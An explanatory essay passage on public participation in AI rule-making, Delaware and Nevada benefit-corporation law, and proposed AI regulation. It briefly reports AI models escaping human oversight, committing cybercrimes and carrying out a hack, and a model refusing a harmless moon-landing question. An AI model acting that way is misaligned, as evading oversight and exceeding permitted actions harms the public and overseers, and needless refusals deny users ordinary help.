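Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on rules that members of the public had helped to write. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers produced a public version with 1,002 American adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

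The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on one another's short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all those available, before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and whatever they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they rejected the idea that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so.

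To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then multiplied the probability of agreement in one group by the probability in the other:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. A statement with 95% support in one group and 65% in the other scores only about 0.62, even if the first group is so much larger that this statement has more supporters overall. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the second statement would have been excluded.

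This method keeps a large group from overruling a small one by leaving out the most divisive statements. The public's constitution therefore gave little guidance on the questions where people need a way to settle a disagreement. Huang and colleagues also left the model to make its own trade-offs when two principles conflicted.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended more to encourage good behaviour than to forbid bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

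The two models scored almost equally on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard model) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine social categories that the researchers tested. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Human raters saw no significant difference in how helpful the models were. These results suggest that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. But none of the tests directly measured how well the model followed its constitution.

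The public had considerable freedom to propose rules for Anthropic's chatbot, but could not vote against building it. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic also did not commit to using the result, though Ovadya and colleagues report that it later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

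### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. It chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between five and twenty prompts and explained their choices.

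OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matched their views. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may sometimes have predicted what people would like instead of applying the written rules.

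A researcher and an AI model separately turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which went through OpenAI's internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI also said it would be less likely to accept changes to the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules, which override all the others, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

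OpenAI has not abandoned this approach. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in it to help keep humanity in control of AI. But relying on AI to interpret the public's views may create a new problem. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for using AI to help people deliberate, but finds only that parts of the process can work in carefully designed settings. It also endorses advice from Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali to keep language models at arm's length from formal democratic processes. The models can still help citizens find information, organise and hold leaders to account. If a survey like OpenAI's ever became binding, this advice would count against letting a company's own model draft the rules.

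### From consultation to the power of removal

In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described public participation as a ladder. On the lowest rungs, officials manage the public's opinions. On the middle rungs, they consult people but do not have to follow their advice, which Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens share or hold the power to decide only on the top rungs.

Ovadya and colleagues draw finer distinctions for AI. At their lowest level of public involvement, a democratic process only informs the company. At the next, the company must carry out the public's decision unless it amends or vetoes that decision under rules set in advance. Above that, the decision is binding. At the second-highest level, certain events, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically trigger a binding process. At the highest, the public also controls when and how such processes take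 place.

The power to remove a company's leaders is at the far end of the scale. A binding vote settles only the question put to voters, whereas the power of removal also covers decisions that nobody put to a vote. People usually use it after the harm is done, but directors who know they can lose their seats have a reason to think ahead.

| Exercise | Who set the agenda | Was the company bound? | Place on the scale |
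| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI offered questions; teams could write their own | No | Consultation |
| OpenAI's risk ranking, 2023 | OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project | No | Consultation |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose the topic; participants proposed rules | No | Consultation |
| Meta's Community Forums on AI | Meta | No | Consultation |
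| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | OpenAI | No | Consultation |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts | The board, which picks from users' appeals and Meta's referrals | Yes | Binding decisions, but not by the public |

Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether the company should have removed particular posts from its social networks. Its decisions show that a technology company can submit to an outside body, at least on narrow questions. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's broader policy advice is not binding. Meta's Community Forums aim to be representative, but they only inform the company. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) finds that approaches such as public constitutions give people little opportunity to contest the power structures of the AI industry.

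Anthropic could quite easily have moved its experiment up the scale. According to Ovadya and colleagues, setting rules in advance for editing and rejecting the public's principles would have raised it to the second level, and promising to adopt those principles would have raised it to the third. Giving the public the power of removal would require a much larger change. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the guardian bodies choose all or most of the directors, and whether their trustees may speak for humanity is a separate dispute.

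A company willing to obey the public would still need a legal way to bind itself. If its board promised to accept a citizens' panel's decision and the panel voted to shelve a profitable model, the directors would still owe their fiduciary duties, and shareholders might challenge the promise in court unless the company's charter allowed it.

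## Binding a company to a public purpose: the law of the public-benefit corporation

The charter of a public-benefit corporation (PBC) permits its directors to give up profit for a purpose that the charter names, and investors can find this out before they buy shares. A motto has no such legal force. ABC News points out that "Don't Be Evil", which Google featured prominently in its 2004 prospectus, was not legally binding.

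### The case for binding a company from inside

People inside an AI company are usually the first to know that a model is dangerous. If a test shows that a model could help someone design a pathogen, the safety staff may know the same day, while a regulator may hear weeks later and a legislature may take years to respond. Anthropic, quoted by Fan and Nguyen, explains its structure by saying that AI is advancing so rapidly that the laws and social norms restraining other risky businesses "have yet to catch up".

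Regulators write general rules in advance, but much of a company's effect on the public comes from daily decisions that no rule anticipated. Managers choose how long to test a model, which faults to fix before launch and which customers to refuse. The directors who hire those managers can influence all these choices in every country where the company does business.

A legally binding public purpose matters most when harm is profitable. Suppose a company could sell a tool that writes persuasive messages, and expects fraudsters to be among its best customers. The sale is legal, and no victim could trace a fraud back to the company. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that this benefits shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). If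 they are sure the tool would never hurt the company, they have little legal basis for refusing to sell it. Directors of a public-benefit corporation do have a legal basis for refusing, because the victims' interests count in their own right.

The legal purpose in a company's charter also remains in force after its founders retire, sell their shares or change their minds, until shareholders vote to change it.

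### Whose interests should directors serve?

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case against such purposes in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). Friedman argued that managers work for the shareholders and should make as much money for them as law and ethical custom allow. A manager who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the money. Taxing and spending are a government's job, and nobody elected the manager to do them. Shareholders who care about the cause can donate their own dividends.

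This argument is partly about democracy, and it applies with some force to AI companies. A board that gives up billions "for humanity" is making a public decision without a public mandate, but a board that risks other people's lives has no mandate either. Friedman's answer to that problem works only if governments have already written adequate laws.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, also economists, found a different gap in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Donating dividends works only if shareholders can undo a harm about as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. If a shop sells high-capacity ammunition magazines, its shareholders would have to spend far more than the profit on the sale to get them back off the streets. The same is true of an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Hart and Zingales conclude that managers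 should pursue what shareholders want, which may include less harm as well as more money, and that shareholders should vote on such choices.

Shareholders may want to avoid harm more than share prices reflect. Someone with $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose about $13 if a delay cost the company $2 billion. Many people would pay $13 to make a dangerous product safer. Even so, the proposal gives a say only to people who own shares, and gives larger shareholders more of it.

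In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue that directors will keep favouring shareholders, who elect them and whose gains they share through their pay. They doubt that directors would protect other people even if the law encouraged it. After a group of companies signed a pledge in 2019 to serve all their "stakeholders", Bebchuk and Tallarita asked who had approved each company's decision. Of the 48 companies that replied, only one said that its board had. If the companies had expected the pledge to change how they did business, more of them would presumably have asked their directors first.

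Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel later studied more than 100 private-equity buyouts in states that let directors consider employees and communities when selling a company. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very little for anyone else. Bebchuk and Tallarita also fear that promises of self-restraint weaken the demand for regulation, and that directors who answer to every group can excuse any failure by saying they were serving a different group.

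Defenders of the PBC can reply that those states only allowed directors to consider people other than shareholders, whereas a PBC's directors must. But the directors' incentives stay the same if shareholders still elect them. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than the PBC form by letting a guardian body choose all or most of the directors. This answers Bebchuk and Tallarita better than a new duty alone. How much the duty adds depends on the wording of the statute.

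### Delaware's statute

Delaware created the public-benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The rules specific to PBCs are in the Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, which has eight short sections, numbered 361 to 368. Ordinary corporate law governs PBCs in all other respects.

The charter must identify at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The statute sets no minimum size for the benefit, so free concerts in one small town would qualify, as would the responsible development of AI for all humanity.

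Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and the named public benefit, but it does not weight or rank them. A board might give up $2 billion in profit to avoid a small risk to the public, or accept the risk to earn the profit, and could describe either decision as a balance.

Under section 365(b), directors who have made such a decision satisfy their fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is easy to meet, because a decision fails it only if no sensible person would approve. Owning shares does not by itself make a director "interested", so a director with $500 million in stock can count as disinterested when voting on a launch that would raise the share price.

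Directors also owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so a charter that names humanity as the beneficiary does not allow anyone to sue on that basis. In a nonprofit, the attorney general can act for the beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to Delaware News (2025). The PBC sections give the attorney general no such role. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser, told Lawfare that even a PBC is "very different" from a nonprofit, which must put its charitable purpose above all else.

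At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore chooses the standards and assesses the company against them. The company need not publish the statement or have it checked by outsiders unless its charter or bylaws require this. According to the law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), many other states were stricter and required companies to publish annual reports and submit to outside evaluation.

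Under Section 367, only shareholders who own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares may sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Even if a suit succeeded, the directors would probably not have to pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Until 2020, a PBC that wanted a failure to balance to be treated as carelessness had to write this into its charter. Now, if the directors had no conflict of interest, the failure doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says otherwise.

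Leaving the form has also become easier. Under the Delaware General Assembly's original 2013 law, *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, a company could drop its PBC status only with the approval of two-thirds of each class of shares, including shares that normally had no vote. By 2020 the requirement was two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote. The Assembly's *Chapter 256* removed this requirement, and a majority is now enough. The Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) made the same change for ordinary companies that want to become PBCs, which originally needed the approval of 90% of each class.

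Before July 2020, a company needed two-thirds of the votes to give up PBC status or rewrite its named benefit. Founders with 55% of the votes could not make either change alone, but now they can, provided the board proposes it. A company can still set a higher threshold in its own charter. Otherwise, its board and a majority of the votes are enough to change or remove its public purpose.

### Nevada's stricter version

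Nevada's law requires more of a company and lets more people enforce it. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* requires every benefit corporation to pursue a "general public benefit", meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole.

| | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | At least one specific benefit, which the company chooses | A general public benefit; specific benefits are optional |
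| Directors' duty | Balance three sets of interests | Consider seven listed factors, including employees, society and the environment |
| Report | At least every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's public website |
| Outside standard for the report | Optional | Required, but without an outside audit |
| Who can sue over the duty | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million in shares if the company is listed | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a share class, owners of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the company's own rules authorise |
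| Vote to leave the form | A majority, unless the charter sets a higher threshold | Two-thirds of each share class, including non-voting shares |

A director of a Nevada benefit corporation who opposed releasing a dangerous model and was outvoted could go to court without owning shares. The company could also give that right to an outsider, such as a citizens' panel or a safety institute. This could give the public consultations described in the previous section some legal force, though companies are not obliged to do it.

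Nevada's statute allows only the people it lists to bring such a claim, and the attorney general is not among them. The attorney general might still act under other laws, such as those against deceptive advertising, but the statute gives the office no power to make a company pursue its public benefit. Directors in Nevada, like those in Delaware, owe no duty to the beneficiaries, and the company pays no damages for failing to create the benefit.

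xAI stopped being a public-benefit corporation in May 2024 despite the stricter rules. Requiring a two-thirds vote of every class of shares protects a company's mission only if enough shareholders want to protect it.

### The first court ruling

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, thirteen years after the state created the form. The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower needed money, and a committee of independent directors negotiated a $20 million rescue with two existing investors. The deal raised the investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing among other things that the committee had not properly checked whether anyone would offer better terms.

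Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, does not bind PBC directors. The rule requires directors selling control of a company to seek the best price, and Cook reasoned that PBC directors cannot both maximise the price and balance it against other interests. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that Cook separated what directors must do from how closely a court examines whether they did it. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that he left open whether courts might review PBC sales under some modified form of the stricter scrutiny they usually apply to sales of control.

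Cook dismissed the claims under section 365(b). In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) explain that the shareholders had complained mainly about money and had not challenged the committee's balancing as a whole. Cook also read the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as ruling out only corporate waste, which in Delaware law means roughly giving away company assets for nothing of value.

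The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarised the ruling by writing that PBC directors "can and must" balance. Their permission to do so is now quite strong. Had Twitter been a PBC, its board could have weighed the effects on public debate against Musk's price and perhaps refused the offer. The duty to balance is much weaker, because the test that protects directors when they sacrifice profit also protects them when they put profit first. A PBC has to name a benefit, consider it and report to shareholders, but it need not give up any particular amount of profit.

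Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, another law firm's account, advises PBC boards to keep a clear record of how they weighed all three interests. The advice is sensible, and a board that has to write down its reasons may think harder about the public. But it may also learn to put the right wording in the minutes without giving the public more thought. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* were investors who wanted better terms, so the case does not show how a court would treat shareholders who accused a board of neglecting the public.

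Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, argues that at a company like OpenAI the law protects directors in the wrong direction. Delaware designed the public-benefit corporation for ordinary businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, so its rules shield directors who do not maximise profit. If a company starts with a mission and adds profit later, those rules shield directors who depart from the mission. Goldblatt also thinks that a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity gives a court no benchmark for judging whether directors have properly balanced it against profit.

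### A delayed model and a released one

Suppose a listed AI company worth $1.5 trillion has a new model ready. Its testers think the model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the board delays the release for three months to investigate. The delay costs the company $2 billion in sales.

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, any shareholder who owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong can try to sue the directors on the company's behalf. OpenCasebook notes that the general rule for such suits sets no minimum holding, so one share is enough. The shareholder must first ask the board to bring the claim itself, or show why asking would be pointless.

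The suit would almost certainly fail. The directors could argue that a disaster would bring lawsuits, government bans and the loss of customers, so the delay protects the company's long-run value. Two billion dollars is about 0.13% of what the company is worth, and courts let informed, unconflicted boards take much larger risks.

The directors would face more legal risk if they said openly that a decision would not benefit shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery ruled against the controllers of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website, who had tried to protect its community-service culture from a shareholder that wanted more profit. The court held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not adopt a policy that openly rejected increasing its value for shareholders. An AI company's board would invite the same complaint if it announced that a delay was right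 but would never pay for itself, and would be safer justifying the delay as good for the company's reputation.

If the company were a PBC, fewer shareholders could sue over the balance the board had struck, because they would need a minimum holding. At an unlisted company worth $1.5 trillion, that minimum would be 2% of the shares, or $30 billion, which few investors could hold in one company. Because this company is listed, $2 million in shares is enough. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that would be about 24,100 shares, and 200 people with $10,000 each could reach the minimum together. Listing therefore exposes a PBC to more pressure for profit, but it also reduces the holding needed to enforce the public purpose, in this case by a factor of 15,000.

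The shareholders would have even less chance of winning than in an ordinary corporation. Protecting the public from a weapon is plainly among the interests the directors must balance, and they had read the test results. They could also give their real reason for the delay, even if they expected shareholders never to recover the $2 billion. For a three-month delay, the PBC form would probably affect the board's stated reasons more than its options. It would matter more if the directors wanted to withhold the model permanently or refuse a buyer who planned to release it.

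Now suppose the board reads the same warning and releases the model because a rival is about to launch a similar one. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation could sue if the decision later damaged the company, but they would generally have to show bad faith, such as ignoring clear signs of illegal conduct or making no attempt to monitor a central risk. Courts occasionally let such claims proceed. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court did so against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for overseeing food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. The AI company's directors had a system and discussed its warnings, so they would be much harder to sue.

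In a PBC, holders of $2 million in shares could also claim that the board had failed to balance the interests it must consider. They would still have to overcome section 365(b). The directors were informed, their own shares do not give them a conflict of interest, and a sensible person might accept the risk to keep up with a less careful rival. The plaintiffs would have a better chance if the board had never asked for the test results, or if a director had a separate financial interest in the launch, such as a stake in a major customer.

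They would also need a reason to sue. The launch might well raise the value of their shares, and any damages would normally go to the company rather than to them. A pension fund or campaign group might sue on principle, but to sue on the company's behalf it would generally have to own shares before the board made its decision. It could not buy them in response to an alarming launch. It would also need evidence. Akerman, another law firm, notes that the court in *Drakes Landing* repeatedly stressed the plaintiffs' failure to obtain the company's books and records, which shareholders can request before they sue.

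A resident of a city threatened by the weapon could not bring a balancing claim. Anyone the weapon injured might sue the company for damages, but only after the injury, and they could do so whatever the company's legal form. A court order against the board might also come too late, especially if the company had already published the model's weights.

### The record outside AI

More than 40 American states allow some kind of benefit corporation. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, an annual survey from New York University, confirmed nearly 7,000 of them in public records for 2025–2026. Colorado had more than 3,000, though only about 1,000 were in good standing, and New York had more than 2,000. The researchers expect Delaware to be among the states with the most benefit corporations, but they found no comprehensive public list for it.

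Outsiders therefore cannot easily count Delaware's PBCs, let alone check whether they send shareholders the required statements. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the annual reports of early benefit corporations in states with public reporting and found that fewer than one in ten had complied. Most were small, young companies, and a large listed company with a legal department would probably do better. But widespread neglect of such a simple duty suggests that nobody was enforcing it.

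The listed PBCs show at least that a PBC can raise money on the stock market. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, listed as a conventional corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, with nearly all votes cast in favour. Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are also listed PBCs.

These companies chose purposes that fit easily with their businesses. Veeva's is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs. Lemonade gives some of its unclaimed premiums to charities that customers choose, and Warby Parker donates glasses when it sells them. The gifts cost money, but they also attract customers, and the companies can plan for them. In an Associated Press story, Sarah Kreps said that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly. A board would face a much harder choice than these companies do if it had to give up billions because of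 a danger that might never materialise.

The French food company Danone came closer to such a test. In June 2020, its shareholders voted almost unanimously to adopt a similar French form, the *entreprise à mission*. Within a year, investors unhappy with its financial results had pressed the board into removing Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Danone kept its legal mission, and the case does not prove that these investors opposed it. But they did not need to challenge the mission in court to force out the executive who had championed it. Shareholders of a Delaware PBC can likewise replace directors who give up too much profit, unless the charter lets someone else choose the board.

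## The case for public regulation and ownership

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken the power to choose most or all of their directors away from investors and given it to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The foundation's directors and the trust's trustees choose their own successors. Supporters of public regulation may admire these people but object that the public did not choose them and cannot remove them.

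Supporters also think that one company's charter cannot prevent a danger that several companies can create. Suppose five developers are each about to finish a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and each has a board with an 80% chance of shelving it. If the boards decide independently, the chance that all five models are shelved is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one of these fairly careful companies would probably release its model. A board that knows this may conclude that its own restraint would cost billions without keeping such a model off the market. A law that binds all five companies would remove this reason for releasing one.

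In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the US Senate for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", would set binding safety standards and independent audits would be mandatory. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) made a similar appeal in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and gave social media as an earlier case in which Congress had left technology companies to regulate themselves.

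### Who elected the trustees?

In 2000, *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" Oxfam, a charity that fights poverty, had been speaking for the world's poor in talks on debt relief, though they had never voted for it. The political theorist Laura Montanaro calls such groups and people self-appointed representatives in *Who Elected Oxfam?*. She observes in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* that their work is undemocratic on most standard accounts of democracy, however much good it does.

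Montanaro thinks those accounts are too narrow. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, spoke for many Black Americans who had never elected him. Self-appointed representatives can speak for people whom elections leave out, including people harmed by a decision made in another country. But they may serve their donors or investors instead of the people they claim to represent.

In *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, another political theorist, Michael Saward (2016), proposes a test of democratic legitimacy that does not depend on elections. Anyone who claims to represent a group, or to know what is in its interests, makes a "representative claim". The claim becomes democratically legitimate if the appropriate group accepts it under suitable conditions. OpenAI's mission of benefiting "all of humanity" arguably implies such a claim, since the company must judge what would benefit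 everyone. But humanity has no way to accept or reject it. Paying for ChatGPT does not amount to endorsing OpenAI's view of how much danger the public should bear.

The defence of Oxfam also depends on its limited power. Oxfam had to persuade governments and the World Bank, which could ignore it. The trustees of an AI company can speak for humanity and then choose the directors who make its decisions. Their position would be closer to Oxfam's if they had to convince a public regulator.

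*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two models of accountability. In the delegation model, powerful people answer to those who gave them their power. In the participation model, they answer to those whom their decisions affect. An election can satisfy both, because voters grant the power and also live under it. Anthropic's trustees got their power from the company, and the people affected by its AI systems cannot dismiss them, so the trustees are not answerable to the public under either model.

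Grant and Keohane do not think shareholders can fill this gap, because shareholders have little reason to object when a company profits at outsiders' expense. Pressure on a company's reputation can help. In the late 1990s, for example, activists pressed Nike over conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though the company had not necessarily broken any law. Such pressure works best on brands that consumers know. A boycott might hurt the maker of a famous chatbot but would do much less harm to a developer that sells mainly to other companies or to governments.

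### The power of philanthropists

The OpenAI Foundation controls an AI company and has one of the world's largest charitable fortunes. Even a foundation that only gives money away has a kind of public power, which political theorists have studied closely.

Rob Reich's essay in Boston Review begins with the judge Richard Posner, who called a perpetual charitable foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". Voters cannot remove its trustees, it has no customers to lose, and the groups that want its money are unlikely to criticise it. The public also pays for part of its work through tax relief. In a story Reich retells, the financier George Soros told his foundation's staff that the money was his, and a junior employee replied that about half of it would otherwise have gone to the Treasury.

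Reich still defends foundations. They can pay for things that most voters don't want, and they can spend decades on an experiment, while politicians need results before the next election. American foundations helped create public libraries and the 911 emergency number, which governments then expanded. This is a good defence of the OpenAI Foundation's grants for medical research, but a poor one of its control over OpenAI. The experiments Reich has in mind stay fairly small until a government or a company adopts them, and those that fail are dropped, but a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone knows whether the experiment has failed.

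Emma Saunders-Hastings, also a political theorist, argues that philanthropy can damage democracy even when it does good. Her example, in the Prindle Institute interview *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), is the Gates Foundation, which offered money to US states applying for federal education grants if they followed its priorities for school reform. Nobody was acting selfishly and the children may have benefited, but a rich donor gained influence over a policy that voters should control.

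Her other concern is paternalism, in which donors expect recipients to accept the donors' view of what is good for them. Giving goods instead of cash can be paternalistic, though giving vaccines need not be if the recipients could not buy them. By the same reasoning, paying for research into a disease is not paternalistic, because patients cannot buy a cure that does not exist. The Foundation's plan to make society resilient to AI is more troubling, since citizens have a strong claim to decide together what to protect and what to give up for it.

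Saunders-Hastings does not conclude that governments should take over everything philanthropists do, because real governments often disregard people's interests too. In *Private virtues, public vices*, a review of her book, Boesch (2024) quotes her view that elite giving can be acceptable as a "countervailing force to other, more powerful undemocratic influences". This may be the best defence of the guardian bodies. Investors' power over AI is no more democratic than the trustees', so trustees who restrain investors may be an improvement. But this would not justify trustees overruling an elected legislature.

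### A duty that nobody can enforce

Directors and trustees who say they serve humanity may mean it, but few people can sue them for failing to do so. At a nonprofit, mainly the state attorney general can sue, and at a PBC, only the larger shareholders can.

English judges faced a similar problem in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). A woman had left money for the bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The court struck down the trust, because "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance". Charities are an exception, since a public official can enforce their purposes. On this reasoning, a legal duty to humanity needs someone with standing to enforce it.

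Philosophers disagree about whether duties in general depend on enforcement. In the nineteenth century, John Austin held that having a duty means being liable to punishment for breaking it. H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that people can have an obligation even when they are certain to escape punishment. For Hart, an obligation depends on a rule that people treat as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising others.

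Hart seems right that a duty can exist without being enforceable. Trustees who withhold a model because they believe they owe this to humanity are acting on a duty, even if nobody could have sued them for releasing it. But accountability also requires someone who can judge the trustees and impose consequences, and humanity as a whole can do neither. An unenforceable duty therefore gives the public no protection from careless trustees.

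### Disclosure, audits and approval

Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which comes after a decision, from checks that can stop one in advance. In the US constitution, impeachment is an accountability mechanism and the president's veto is a check. American states have mostly passed AI laws that help people judge developers after they act, and some members of Congress now want a check as well.

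California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is therefore less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

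Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. A Delaware PBC, by contrast, may assess its own public benefit and show the result only to shareholders. Disclosure still has limits, because a company that writes its own safety framework can make it easy to comply with. Grant and Keohane warn that transparency achieves little without standards and sanctions.

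The European Union's AI Act provides stronger sanctions. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

In the United States, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (press release, Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect put the Trump administration's present approach into law. The FRONTIER Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI draft would place government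 evaluators inside the companies, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

If a board releases a dangerous model to keep up with a rival, PBC law leaves it to shareholders to sue, probably in vain. The MONITOR Act would instead require the company to get the regulator's permission before the release. But a rule that covered only public releases would miss dangers from models that a company uses internally. The coalition's letter to the Senate asked for examination before both public release and internal use.

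After an OpenAI model carried out a hack in July 2026, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

Some federal proposals would have taken power away from the states. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes one that would have required large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, but would also have barred states from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

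### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board safety committee of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. They base it on the audit committee, which oversees a listed company's accounts. The safety committee would review the company's rules for managing risk, have outsiders audit them periodically and hold managers to them.

A legal requirement would stop a company from abolishing its committee. But the rest of the board could presumably still outvote the committee, and a company could move to a state with no such rule, as SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents start-up investors, keep a public list of candidates. That would give investors some influence over who oversees the companies they own.

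### Public ownership

A regulator can forbid a company to do something but usually cannot make it build what the public needs, whereas an owner can if its shares carry enough control.

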